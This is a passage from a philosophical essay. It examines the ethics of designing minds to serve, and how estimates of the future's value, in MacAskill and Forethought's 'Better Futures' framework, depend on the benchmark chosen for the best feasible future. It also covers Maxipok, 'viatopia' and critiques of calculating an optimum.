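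His second reason concerns where the desires came from. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes Ann, a hard-working graduate student, and Beth, a more relaxed one. A dean hypnotises Beth so that she becomes just like Ann, but Beth then seems much less autonomous than Ann because of what the dean did to her. Bales thinks that people who design a mind as a tool for their own purposes show a lack of respect, like the dean.

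Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends the opposite view, that people may design robots to want to serve them. Defenders of his view can point out that people breed labradors to enjoy fetching, which few consider wrong. Bales answers that labradors have plenty of other desires and much simpler minds. Another objection to Bales is that a designed servant has nothing to complain about, since it would otherwise not exist. Bales replies with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life.

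The slavery example is persuasive against the claim that nobody can wrong a person by creating her. It is less clear that a happy servant who could leave at any time suffers a similar wrong. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a being's history and relations with others. Someone who thinks it depends only on how a mind works now could reject his conclusion. His argument is strongest against creating minds with no life outside their service. He allows that people might create minds that serve them to some extent but also have other desires, which those minds can question and give up.

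The problem would remain even if engineered altruists were made for a noble purpose. Bales thinks people who created minds only to promote the good would be making "mere hammers in the hands of morality". He suspects that designers can respect a mind's autonomy if they choose its goals with its own flourishing in mind and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. But a mind with that freedom might become less altruistic than its designers hoped, and the more they do to guarantee its altruism, the more Bales's objection applies to them.

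### Who may choose people's motives?

Technology that changes motives would turn part of human nature into a soft constraint. On Wiens's account, the town could not build its flood wall because every year 270 households sincerely tried to pay but lost their nerve. If a safe pill could steady them, the town would no longer have that excuse, though Estlund would say that their loss of nerve never excused it.

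The households might still refuse the pill. They could say that the council should not ask them to alter their personalities for the sake of a wall, especially if the effects are permanent. This objection is about what the council may ask of them, so it could be right even if the pill works perfectly. It would be much stronger if the council put the drug in the water supply.

Changing motives could also make bad institutions feasible. Rawls rejected the society that gives one person in ten a far worse life than the rest, partly because those people could not be relied on to support it. Suppose the government could make them content with their place. The society might then be perfectly stable, with a higher average than the alternative, and Rawls could not reject it for asking too much of human nature. He could still object that it is not stable for the right reasons, because their support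 does not come from a sense of justice, but that objection depends on how people should come to accept their institutions, not on what they are able to accept.

It also matters who chooses the motives. An adult who takes a drug to become more patient is changing herself. Parents already shape their children's characters, but children can later question what they learned. A company that designs a digital mind, or a government that designs the next generation, might be able to decide which questions its creations will ever want to ask. Leaving human motives to evolution is hardly fair either, since evolution did not select them for our benefit. And whoever creates a digital mind has to give it some motives, so they cannot avoid the choice by declining to interfere, as parents sometimes can.

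Reasonable people will also disagree about which motives are good. A government that designed children to share its faith could unite a society without the persecution Rawls thought this would require, and the children might never wish they believed something else. Rawls's followers could no longer argue that uniting a society this way will not work, so they would have to argue that it is oppression too, even though nobody resists it.

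## What do estimates of the future's value assume is feasible?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as it could be. His essays, some written with Fin Moorhouse and all published by the research organisation Forethought, are about how to improve the futures in which humanity avoids extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse define 100% as the value of the best future that has some small chance of happening. Other writers have appealed to what advanced technology could achieve, or to the futures still open to us. A higher benchmark gives the same future a lower percentage, but it does not change how much good any particular project would do.

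### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if it does. Extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1, so the expected value of the future is roughly

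S × F + (1 − S) × 0 = SF.

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) derives this formula. It assumes that we cannot affect humanity's chance of surviving in later centuries, so this chance drops out when we compare actions.

Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which MacAskill says is close to his view. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and add (1 − S)F, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise F to 1 and add S(1 − F), or 0.72. The ratio of the two gains is

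S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F) = 0.72 / 0.02 = 36.

Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. The ratio is 1.9 if S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, but 9,801 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. Forethought settles on a ratio of about 100. It also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so these two factors roughly cancel out.

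Multiplying S by F can also overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a world that needs saving may be badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if we learn that we have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the average F falls to 1.9%.

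### Raising the ceiling

Suppose a best feasible future is worth 100 points and the average surviving future is worth 10. Someone then shows that a future worth 1,000 points was feasible all along. The future we expect is the same as before, but F falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the ratio rises to

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.01) = 396.

Eliminating the risk of catastrophe still adds 2 points. The ratio has risen because making every surviving future perfect now adds 792 points instead of 72, and nobody has a way to do that. A realistic project might raise the average surviving future from 10 points to 12, which adds 1.6 points. Another might halve the risk of catastrophe, which adds 1 point. The first project is better by 0.6 points under either ceiling.

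Forethought's method can allow for this if people who raise the ceiling also lower their estimate of how easy progress is. The first project closes 2.2% of the gap when the ceiling is 100 points, but only 0.2% when it is 1,000. Someone who raised the ceiling without making this adjustment would overrate work on flourishing elevenfold. The discovery might also show people how to reach the better future, but then the expected future would improve too.

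The ceiling also affects which futures count as survival. Forethought treats a future as a near-total loss if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where the ceiling is 100%. A future worth 0.5 units therefore counts as survival if the ceiling is 100 units (0.5%), but as an existential catastrophe if the ceiling is 1,000 units (0.05%).

### A ceiling set by probability

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, which leaves a one in 10,000 chance of anything better. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

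These estimates measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth 50% if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Even if such a gamble were slightly better than a guaranteed future, it would not follow that anyone should take it, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives.

A percentile also depends on whose probabilities we use. Forethought's supplement refers to "your probability distribution". In a footnote to the essay, however, MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer the probabilities of an imaginary forecaster who knows far more than we do, but not how chaotic processes will turn out. They also want the ceiling to stay fixed. If it rose whenever people's prospects improved, an action that doubled the value of every future would leave all the percentages unchanged.

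The ceiling can depend heavily on the most extreme possibilities. Suppose the values of surviving futures follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2. The chance that a future is worth more than *x* is then 1/*x*², and the average value is 2. If the ceiling is set at the 99.99th percentile, where 1/*x*² is 0.0001, it equals 100, and the average is 2% of the ceiling. At the 99.9th percentile, the ceiling is about 32, and the average is about 6% of it. With S at 0.8, moving from the higher percentile to the lower one reduces the ratio from 196 to 59.

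If futures instead ranged evenly from 1 to 3, the average would still be 2, but the ceiling would be almost exactly 3 at either percentile, so the average future would score 67%. Someone who says that F is low therefore has to estimate how good both a typical future and the best one in 10,000 futures would be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have some reasons to expect a long tail, meaning that the best uses of a given amount of resources would be far better than most others. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the survey covers experiences people have already had, so it is weak evidence about civilisations that nobody has seen.

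### Three kinds of limit

A future at the 99.99th percentile has some chance of happening, but that is a poor guide to what people are able to do. Suppose the world's governments could agree on a treaty that would lead to a future worth 1,000 points. They would have an even chance of succeeding if they tried, but there is only a one in 100,000 chance that they will. This future is too unlikely to affect the percentile, so the ceiling might be 100 points. The governments' reluctance lowers the ceiling just as a law of physics would, although Estlund argued that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it.

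Moorhouse and MacAskill need not confuse the two. Their ceiling is a benchmark for evaluating futures, and it does not release anyone from a duty. It can even include choices that people are very unlikely to make. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a score of 90% that people had done nearly everything they could. In the treaty case, a future that scored 90% would be worth only 9% of what governments could have achieved with an even chance of success.

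The percentile also counts futures that depend on luck, which most accounts of feasibility exclude. A future worth 100 points would help set the ceiling even if it could come about only through a string of coincidences with a chance of one in 5,000. And because the ceiling stays fixed, a future can exceed it. If governments unexpectedly became willing to sign the treaty, their future could score 1,000%.

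Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* sets a much higher ceiling. He asks how many happy people very advanced technology could sustain in the part of the universe we can reach. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion biological people around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If human minds could run on computers powered by the stars, his figures imply about 10³⁸. The ceiling is therefore 10¹⁵ times higher if minds can run on computers, but it is no lower if people are unwilling to settle space.

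Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because even a long delay loses little value compared with never settling space. This conclusion does not require a precise estimate of the maximum population. A delay of ten million years would waste 1% of a future that lasted a billion years, whether it contained 10²³ people at a time or 10³⁸.

Ord (2020) writes in *The precipice* that humanity's potential depends on the futures that remain open to us. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of this potential, including cases where civilisation survives but gets stuck in a terrible form. He thinks people who learned to travel between the stars might have trillions of years and billions of worlds to explore. According to Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he estimates that settlers who travelled seven light years at a time could reach almost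 every star in the galaxy.

"Open to us" is closer to ability than to probability, but it is ambiguous. We could measure our potential by the best future still open, however hard it would be to reach, or by the value we could expect if everyone followed the best available plan from now on. Under the second measure, a wonderful future that would need enormous luck adds little to our potential.

The choice between potential and expected value affects which events count as catastrophes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves distinguishes definitions based on a loss of value, a loss of expected value and a loss of potential. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000 points and a 99% chance of one worth 10, for an expected value of about 20. An irreversible agreement then guarantees a future worth 30. The agreement raises expected value by half but lowers the value of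 the best future still possible by 97%. Someone who measured potential by the best possible future might call the agreement a catastrophe.

The table below uses invented ceilings to compare the approaches. In every row, S is 0.8 and the average surviving future is worth 10 points.

| Ceiling | Points | F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse and MacAskill: the 99.99th percentile | 100 | 10% | 36 |
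| Ord, on the first reading: the best future still open | 1,000 | 1% | 396 |
| Bostrom: the most that advanced technology could sustain | 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,996 |

### How good is a common-sense utopia?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They can live on Earth or beyond and choose among many cultures. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose would probably call this at least a mostly-great future.

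As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give it a score of 0.8 on moral views that put an upper limit on value, and 0.0001 on a view that does not. If value has no limit and is proportional to the resources that people use well, a small civilisation achieves almost none of the value it could have. By their count, humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a society confined to our own galaxy would score about one 20-billionth, however well it used the resources there.

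That last figure assumes that the 99.99th percentile future fills nearly all those galaxies and uses them nearly perfectly. If the chance of such a future were only one in a million, the ceiling would be lower, and a society that filled the Milky Way might score much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people are likely to settle other star systems, but using almost everything in almost the best way is far more demanding. They also think people are very unlikely to reach such a future unless they deliberately aim for it. So their figure depends on at least a one in 10,000 chance that people will aim for such a future and achieve it.

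A limit on value makes high scores easier to reach only if it is the right kind of limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vastly many other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so the value humanity adds is again roughly proportional to its resources.

We could instead set a limit on how much value humanity can add, and count good and bad things separately. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit on good, an equal amount of bad should get more than halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation that spanned the universe and was perfect except for one star system of misery would then score less than 50%.

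We could also subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, which makes a mostly-great future much easier to achieve. But suppose that a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery. The total is zero, as with extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia would raise it above 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much. They conclude that most plausible moral views make a mostly-great future hard to reach. But someone confident that the common-sense utopia is nearly ideal could take this conclusion as a reason to doubt the ways of adding up value they consider.

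A future with a low score need not be bleak, as Moorhouse pointed out when he answered readers' questions in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026. Even in a future that scored 1/100,000, people's joy and freedom would be entirely real, and could far exceed all the good that humanity has achieved so far.

### When one flaw spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a single mistake could eliminate most of the future's value. For example, people might treat digital minds as property, or fill the galaxy with blissful beings when knowledge and friendship matter more than bliss. To illustrate, they suppose that the future's value is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the 0.03 brings their product down to 0.02, even though their average is 0.78.

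If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any score from 0 to 1, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill give 0.48, the 99.9th percentile, as the best feasible value. If the ceiling is set at the 99.99th percentile instead, it rises to about 0.64. The average future then achieves about 5% of the ceiling, and only about six futures in 1,000 are mostly great.

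These results depend on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also make good decisions about wellbeing and who owns the stars. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would achieve 17% of the ceiling, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The real factors probably lie somewhere between independent and identical, so the model shows one way value could be fragile but doesn't measure the degree of fragility.

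*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, argues that the model has more extreme implications than MacAskill acknowledges. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the futures in which humanity survives astronomically more important than ensuring survival.

This would be right if the ceiling were a perfect score on every factor, but the ceiling is the 99.99th percentile, which also falls as factors are added. With 100 factors, the average product is about 10⁻³⁰ and the 99.99th percentile is only about ten times higher, so F is about 10%. With 200, almost all the expected value lies in futures rarer than one in 10,000, so the average is higher than the 99.99th percentile, which makes that percentile a poor ceiling. Similarly, if one lottery ticket in 100,000 wins a billion pounds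 and the rest win nothing, the average ticket is worth £10,000 but the ticket at the 99.99th percentile is worth nothing.

### Futures worse than extinction

The same post objects that a product of positive factors can never be negative, yet the future could be worse than extinction if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe, mistreat digital minds or punish wrongdoers cruelly. Forethought allows for negative values in its formula, but its argument for raising S assumes that F is positive.

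A small chance of a terrible future could change this. Suppose 95% of surviving futures have an average value of 0.03, and the other 5% are as bad as a best feasible future is good. F is then 0.95 × 0.03 − 0.05, or about −0.02, so a higher chance of survival makes the expected future worse. On one of the moral views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, the worst feasible future scores −10,000, so a one in 100,000 chance of it would cancel out an expected value of 0.1.

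We could fix the model by letting one factor, such as the balance of happiness over suffering, range from −1 to 1. But improving another factor would then sometimes do harm. If the balance is −0.5, doubling the size of civilisation doubles the harm. According to the post, increasing humanity's power could similarly make the future worse.

When asked a similar question in the April discussion, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were unimportant or very unlikely. That is a good reason to omit them from an essay about improving good futures, but not from an estimate of F. Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill tentatively gives bad things such as suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as comparable goods. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and whether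 F is positive depends on how much less often.

Another reader in the discussion accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned the value of aiming at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. The reader instead pictured society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and asked why its crew should steer for an island they will probably miss when they could look for good waters they can reliably reach. Moorhouse agreed that maximising the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, for instance if it meant giving a few people enormous power and hoping they would use it well. He hoped that in practice people who aim for great futures and people who try to improve the likely ones will mostly do the same things.

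## Which benchmark should be used for futures after advanced AI?

People can rank futures after advanced AI without a benchmark, just as they can rank imperfect societies. A ceiling is useful for judging how well people have used their opportunities, and for that purpose it should be the best they could have done. Higher ceilings, set by physics or by a moral ideal, can reveal possibilities and wrongs that people would otherwise overlook. MacAskill suggests aiming for a society that can steer itself towards a very good future, rather than for a particular end state, but his definition of such a society also relies on a ceiling.

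### The most that physics allows

To calculate the value of the best physically possible future, we would need to know how much matter and energy people could ever reach, how efficiently they could use it, and what is worth making with it. Science can help with the first two. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, estimate that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. They add that if value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then physical limits on computation also limit how much value people can get from a given amount of energy.

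This ceiling is less scientific than it sounds, because it depends on what is worth making, which is an ethical question. Suppose a civilisation works out which life contains the most wellbeing and fills every star system with copies of it. If a future's value is the total wellbeing in it, this one might score nearly 100%. In April 2026 MacAskill proposed a different view, "saturationism". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains that, on this view, each extra life adds less value when many similar lives already exist. The civilisation of copies would then score far lower, although the physics is the same.

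This ceiling is useful because it does not depend on what people now want or consider realistic. Someone who assumed that humanity would always live on one planet might never ask who should own the stars. But the ceiling is so far beyond anyone's plans that falling short of it is little evidence of bad conduct. It can also lead people to conclude that almost all likely futures are worthless because almost all possible arrangements of matter are. That does not follow. MacAskill and Assadi point out that General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

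### The best that realistic institutions could produce

To set a more practical ceiling, we have to decide who is acting, how long they have and which of their motives to treat as fixed. We then have to predict how institutions would work, which Gaus thought we could do reliably only for societies like our own. If we succeed, we learn how much better people could do without a change in human nature, and we may learn which policies would achieve that improvement.

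The danger is in treating unwillingness as a limit on what is possible. Suppose AI companies could easily compensate everyone who loses a job to their products, but are certain to refuse. If we treat their motives as fixed, even the best realistic future leaves those workers poor. A future that leaves them poor might then score 95%, as if the companies had done almost everything they could.

### A moral ideal without limits

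A moral ideal requires no forecasts, but it requires a moral view on which something could be perfect. Justice could be perfect if it means that everyone has what they are due. But without limits on resources, total wellbeing has no maximum, because one more happy life could always improve the world, so a future cannot be scored as a percentage of that maximum. An ideal that ignores resource limits is therefore better suited to measuring justice than overall value.

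The main use of this ideal is to identify wrongs that people won't fix or don't yet know how to fix. If useful digital minds suffered and no engineer could prevent it, someone with this ideal would still see a reason to stop making them or to look for a solution, while someone who asked only for the best available version might not. But we can't tell from the ideal alone whom to blame or what to do next, and copying one part of it can make things worse.

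### One future, three scores

Suppose a future is worth 10 points, the best realistic future is worth 20, the best physically possible future is worth 100, and the moral ideal, on a view where value has an upper limit, is worth 1,000.

| | Best realistic future: 20 | Best physically possible future: 100 | Moral ideal: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a future worth 10 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Score of a future worth 12 | 60% | 12% | 1.2% |
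| Shortfall of the future worth 10 | 10 points | 90 points | 990 points |

Whichever ceiling we choose, the future worth 12 is 2 points, or a fifth, better than the future worth 10. The ceiling changes only the apparent shortfall and any comparison based on closing that shortfall completely, such as Forethought's ratio between the value of perfecting the future and the value of eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

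A large shortfall may also mean that progress is very hard, as Carl Shulman argued in a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their argument. If a great many separate mistakes could each ruin the future, correcting a few of them will achieve almost nothing. Raising a future from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but it adds less than a billionth of the optimum. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of losing an otherwise optimal future would add about a thousand times more. MacAskill agreed that this would be right if 100 such mistakes were possible, but thought it might not be if only five were.

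Percentages are also hard to combine across moral theories. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, a common-sense utopia scores 80% on some theories and 0.01% on another. If two such theories are equally likely, the average score is about 40%, but using that average assumes that a perfect future is equally valuable on both, which MacAskill called "a big mistake" in his reply to Shulman. If we assume instead that the utopia is equally valuable on both, a perfect future is 8,000 times as valuable on the second theory as on the first, and the utopia achieves only 0.02% of a perfect future's average value. MacAskill and Assadi discuss five ways of putting theories on a common scale, including matching their best and worst possible outcomes and matching how bad they consider a stubbed toe. They report no consensus on which is right. Matching a small, familiar harm also lets theories on which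 a perfect future is extremely valuable dominate the calculation, even if they are quite unlikely.

### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, called "Maxipok", that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think this rule would be justified if almost all likely futures were either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever people did. They call this assumption "Dichotomy" and consider three arguments for it.

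MacAskill and Assadi argue that even a reasonably good civilisation might never reach a near-best future. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments in case they changed his mind. Even if value has a low upper limit, so that most surviving civilisations would get close to it, suffering does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so there would still be enormous differences between bad futures.

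The last argument is that the best use of resources may be more than 1,000 times better than most others, so a civilisation that does anything else achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but argue that it would not establish Dichotomy, because different groups may each control some of the resources. If a group with 30% of the stars put them to the best use and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would score about 30%. This seems right if value is proportional to resources, and it gives people a reason to care about how groups divide the stars.

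A high ceiling can make futures look more alike than they are. Futures worth 2, 10 and 18 points score 10%, 50% and 90% against a ceiling of 20, but all score below 2% against a ceiling of 1,000. Someone who saw only the second set of scores might call all three futures nearly worthless, although the last is nine times as good as the first.

MacAskill and Assadi's main example does not need a ceiling at all. Governments could form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction by terrorists with biological weapons from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript *b* for doing nothing and *x* for forming the government. The change in expected value is

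(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from lower risk, and the second is the change in how good a surviving future would be. If the future is worth 10 points without the government, the gain is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 points, and the loss is 0.5 points. Maxipok implies that the government should be formed, but forming it reduces expected value by 0.4 points.

Since Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, one failure does not show that people would do better without it. To do better, they would also need to recognise other ways to improve the future. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, for example, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and requiring countries to renew treaties on digital minds so that early mistakes do not become permanent. They make a good case for considering such policies alongside catastrophic risk, but have less evidence about how well the policies would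 work.

### Planning around a refusal and blaming people for it

Suppose again that the world's governments could sign a treaty but never will, this time a treaty on AI that would lead to a future worth 40 points. Someone planning next year's policy should expect them to refuse, and might reasonably treat 20 points as the most anyone can achieve. If the future turns out to be worth 10 points, it scores 50% against that ceiling.

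Someone deciding how much to blame the governments should use 40 points as the benchmark, because the governments could have reached it. Against that benchmark, the same future scores only 25%. That figure is just a starting point, since a small country whose signature would have changed nothing deserves less blame than a large one whose refusal ended the negotiations.

A foundation deciding what to fund should estimate how much each grant would change the chance of the treaty, or of other improvements, and how many points those changes are worth. It needs neither percentage to do this, though a very high ceiling might still prompt it to look for neglected projects. To judge whether the treaty is fair to digital minds, it needs a moral standard, which an estimate of what governments will accept can't provide.

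### When technology moves the limits

Advanced AI could remove some limits that people now have to plan around. For example, AI that estimated household incomes from cheap data might make cash transfers almost as well targeted as they would be with perfect information about incomes, unless households learned to distort the data. AI might also help with Cohen's problem of how to organise an economy around generosity.

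AI could also make some changeable limits permanent. Laws can change partly because officials die and their successors have different ideas. MacAskill and Assadi, drawing on work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It could copy itself, store backups in many places and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals had not changed. If British slave owners could have entrenched their laws this way in 1787, the abolitionists might never have succeeded.

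A benchmark that moves with technology is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a society is worth 10 points in 2030 and could have reached 20, so it scores 50%. By 2050 it is worth 30 but could have reached 100. Its score has fallen to 30%, even though it is three times as good. Now suppose a dictator takes over and uses AI to rule out any future worth more than 32. The society is still worth 30, but its score rises to 94%.

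The moving ceiling measures how well people use the opportunities they have left, but they can raise their score by destroying opportunities. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, which is a good reason for Moorhouse and MacAskill to judge the best feasible future from today's standpoint. But a fixed ceiling can become outdated if technology makes something possible that nobody had considered, so it is safer to report the points as well as the percentage.

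### Aiming for a waystation

If nobody knows what the best future is like, perhaps people should aim for a society that could find out. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) calls such a society a "viatopia", an intermediate state that is "on track for a near-best future". MacAskill compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to work out where to go. He offers it as an alternative to utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and to "protopianism", which deals with urgent problems one at a time.

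MacAskill provisionally suggests that a viatopia might have things that are useful whatever its people aim for, like Rawls's primary goods: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to coordinate and trade, and very little risk of catastrophe. Its people might also keep many options open, reflect on their values and hold debates in which better arguments tend to win. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection" that he and Ord proposed earlier, a stable period in which people are safe from disaster and discuss what a good future would be.

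In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Oddly, if the best feasible future is worth 100 points, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of extinction qualifies, because its expected value is 54, while a society certain to remain a common-sense utopia worth 10 does not. If the best feasible future turned out to be worth 1,000 points, the first society would no longer qualify, although nothing about it had changed. The list, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe, is a better guide for policy than the definition. For people who doubt that value has such precise quantities, MacAskill offers an alternative definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

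Viatopia avoids one problem with distant targets, since people can work towards it without knowing which society is best. MacAskill also told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent any errors we cannot yet see. But when MacAskill posted the essay on a forum, David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. MacAskill could answer that people with very different ideals can agree that a nuclear war would be bad for all of them. This answer works less well for the goal of having debates in which better arguments win. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that nobody has found a universally accepted method of reflecting on values.

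The theory of second best is a problem here too. If a society had new technology but could not coordinate, small groups might gain the means to kill millions. Stable institutions whose members never questioned their values could preserve a terrible mistake. A society with half the features on MacAskill's list might therefore be worse than one with none. Mathers also points out that the essay does not discuss concentrations of wealth or power, which could determine who steers society.

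Another reader, Simon, asked when a viatopian and a protopian would act differently. They might differ over a company that claims an asteroid. The claim harms nobody today, so a protopian dealing with urgent problems would ignore it, while a viatopian might want to stop it from becoming a precedent for dividing up space. But someone who compared whole paths, as Sen could, might reach the same conclusion as the viatopian without the idea of a viatopia.

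Simon also suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on the harm that firms do to others, might be a good route to viatopia. Ord replied that the economic theorem behind this idea guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome in which one person flourished and eight billion were miserable could meet that condition. Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution. So even people who leave the final goal open need some standard for judging the stages before it.

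A society may also eventually have to choose which future to aim for. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. If near-best futures are as rare among the possibilities as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, a society that kept its options open for ever would probably not reach one.

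### Can anyone calculate the best future?

The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, rejects measuring futures against a calculated maximum. Its essay criticises saturationism for treating a future's value as a quantity that a theorist can work out from outside. The essay follows John Stuart Mill, who thought that people find out which lives are good through "experiments in living", and the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that we cannot know today what we will learn only tomorrow. For example, someone who listed the best possible experiences in 1700 would have left out film and jazz.

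Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others. When a reader asked whether it was against theorising, it replied that it objects to people who build their preferences into a formula and then present the result as if they had derived it. This objection applies less to MacAskill than the reply suggests because, by the institute's own account, he openly fits his formula to moral intuitions. Writing down a formula can also expose conflicts between those intuitions. If additional suffering eventually stops counting, a billion tortured lives may be about as bad as a trillion, but if it never stops counting, a tiny chance of immense suffering can outweigh everything else.

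The institute's argument is stronger against measuring futures by the best possible one than against comparing them with each other, as Sen recommended. To calculate the value of the best possible future, we would need to know every good thing people could ever discover and how much of each they could have. Mill's experiments in living are one way of finding out, and they resemble the exploration and reflection that MacAskill hopes for in a viatopia. MacAskill and the institute could both support letting communities try very different ways of living, even if they disagreed about whether anyone could calculate what percentage of the best possible future those communities had achieved.
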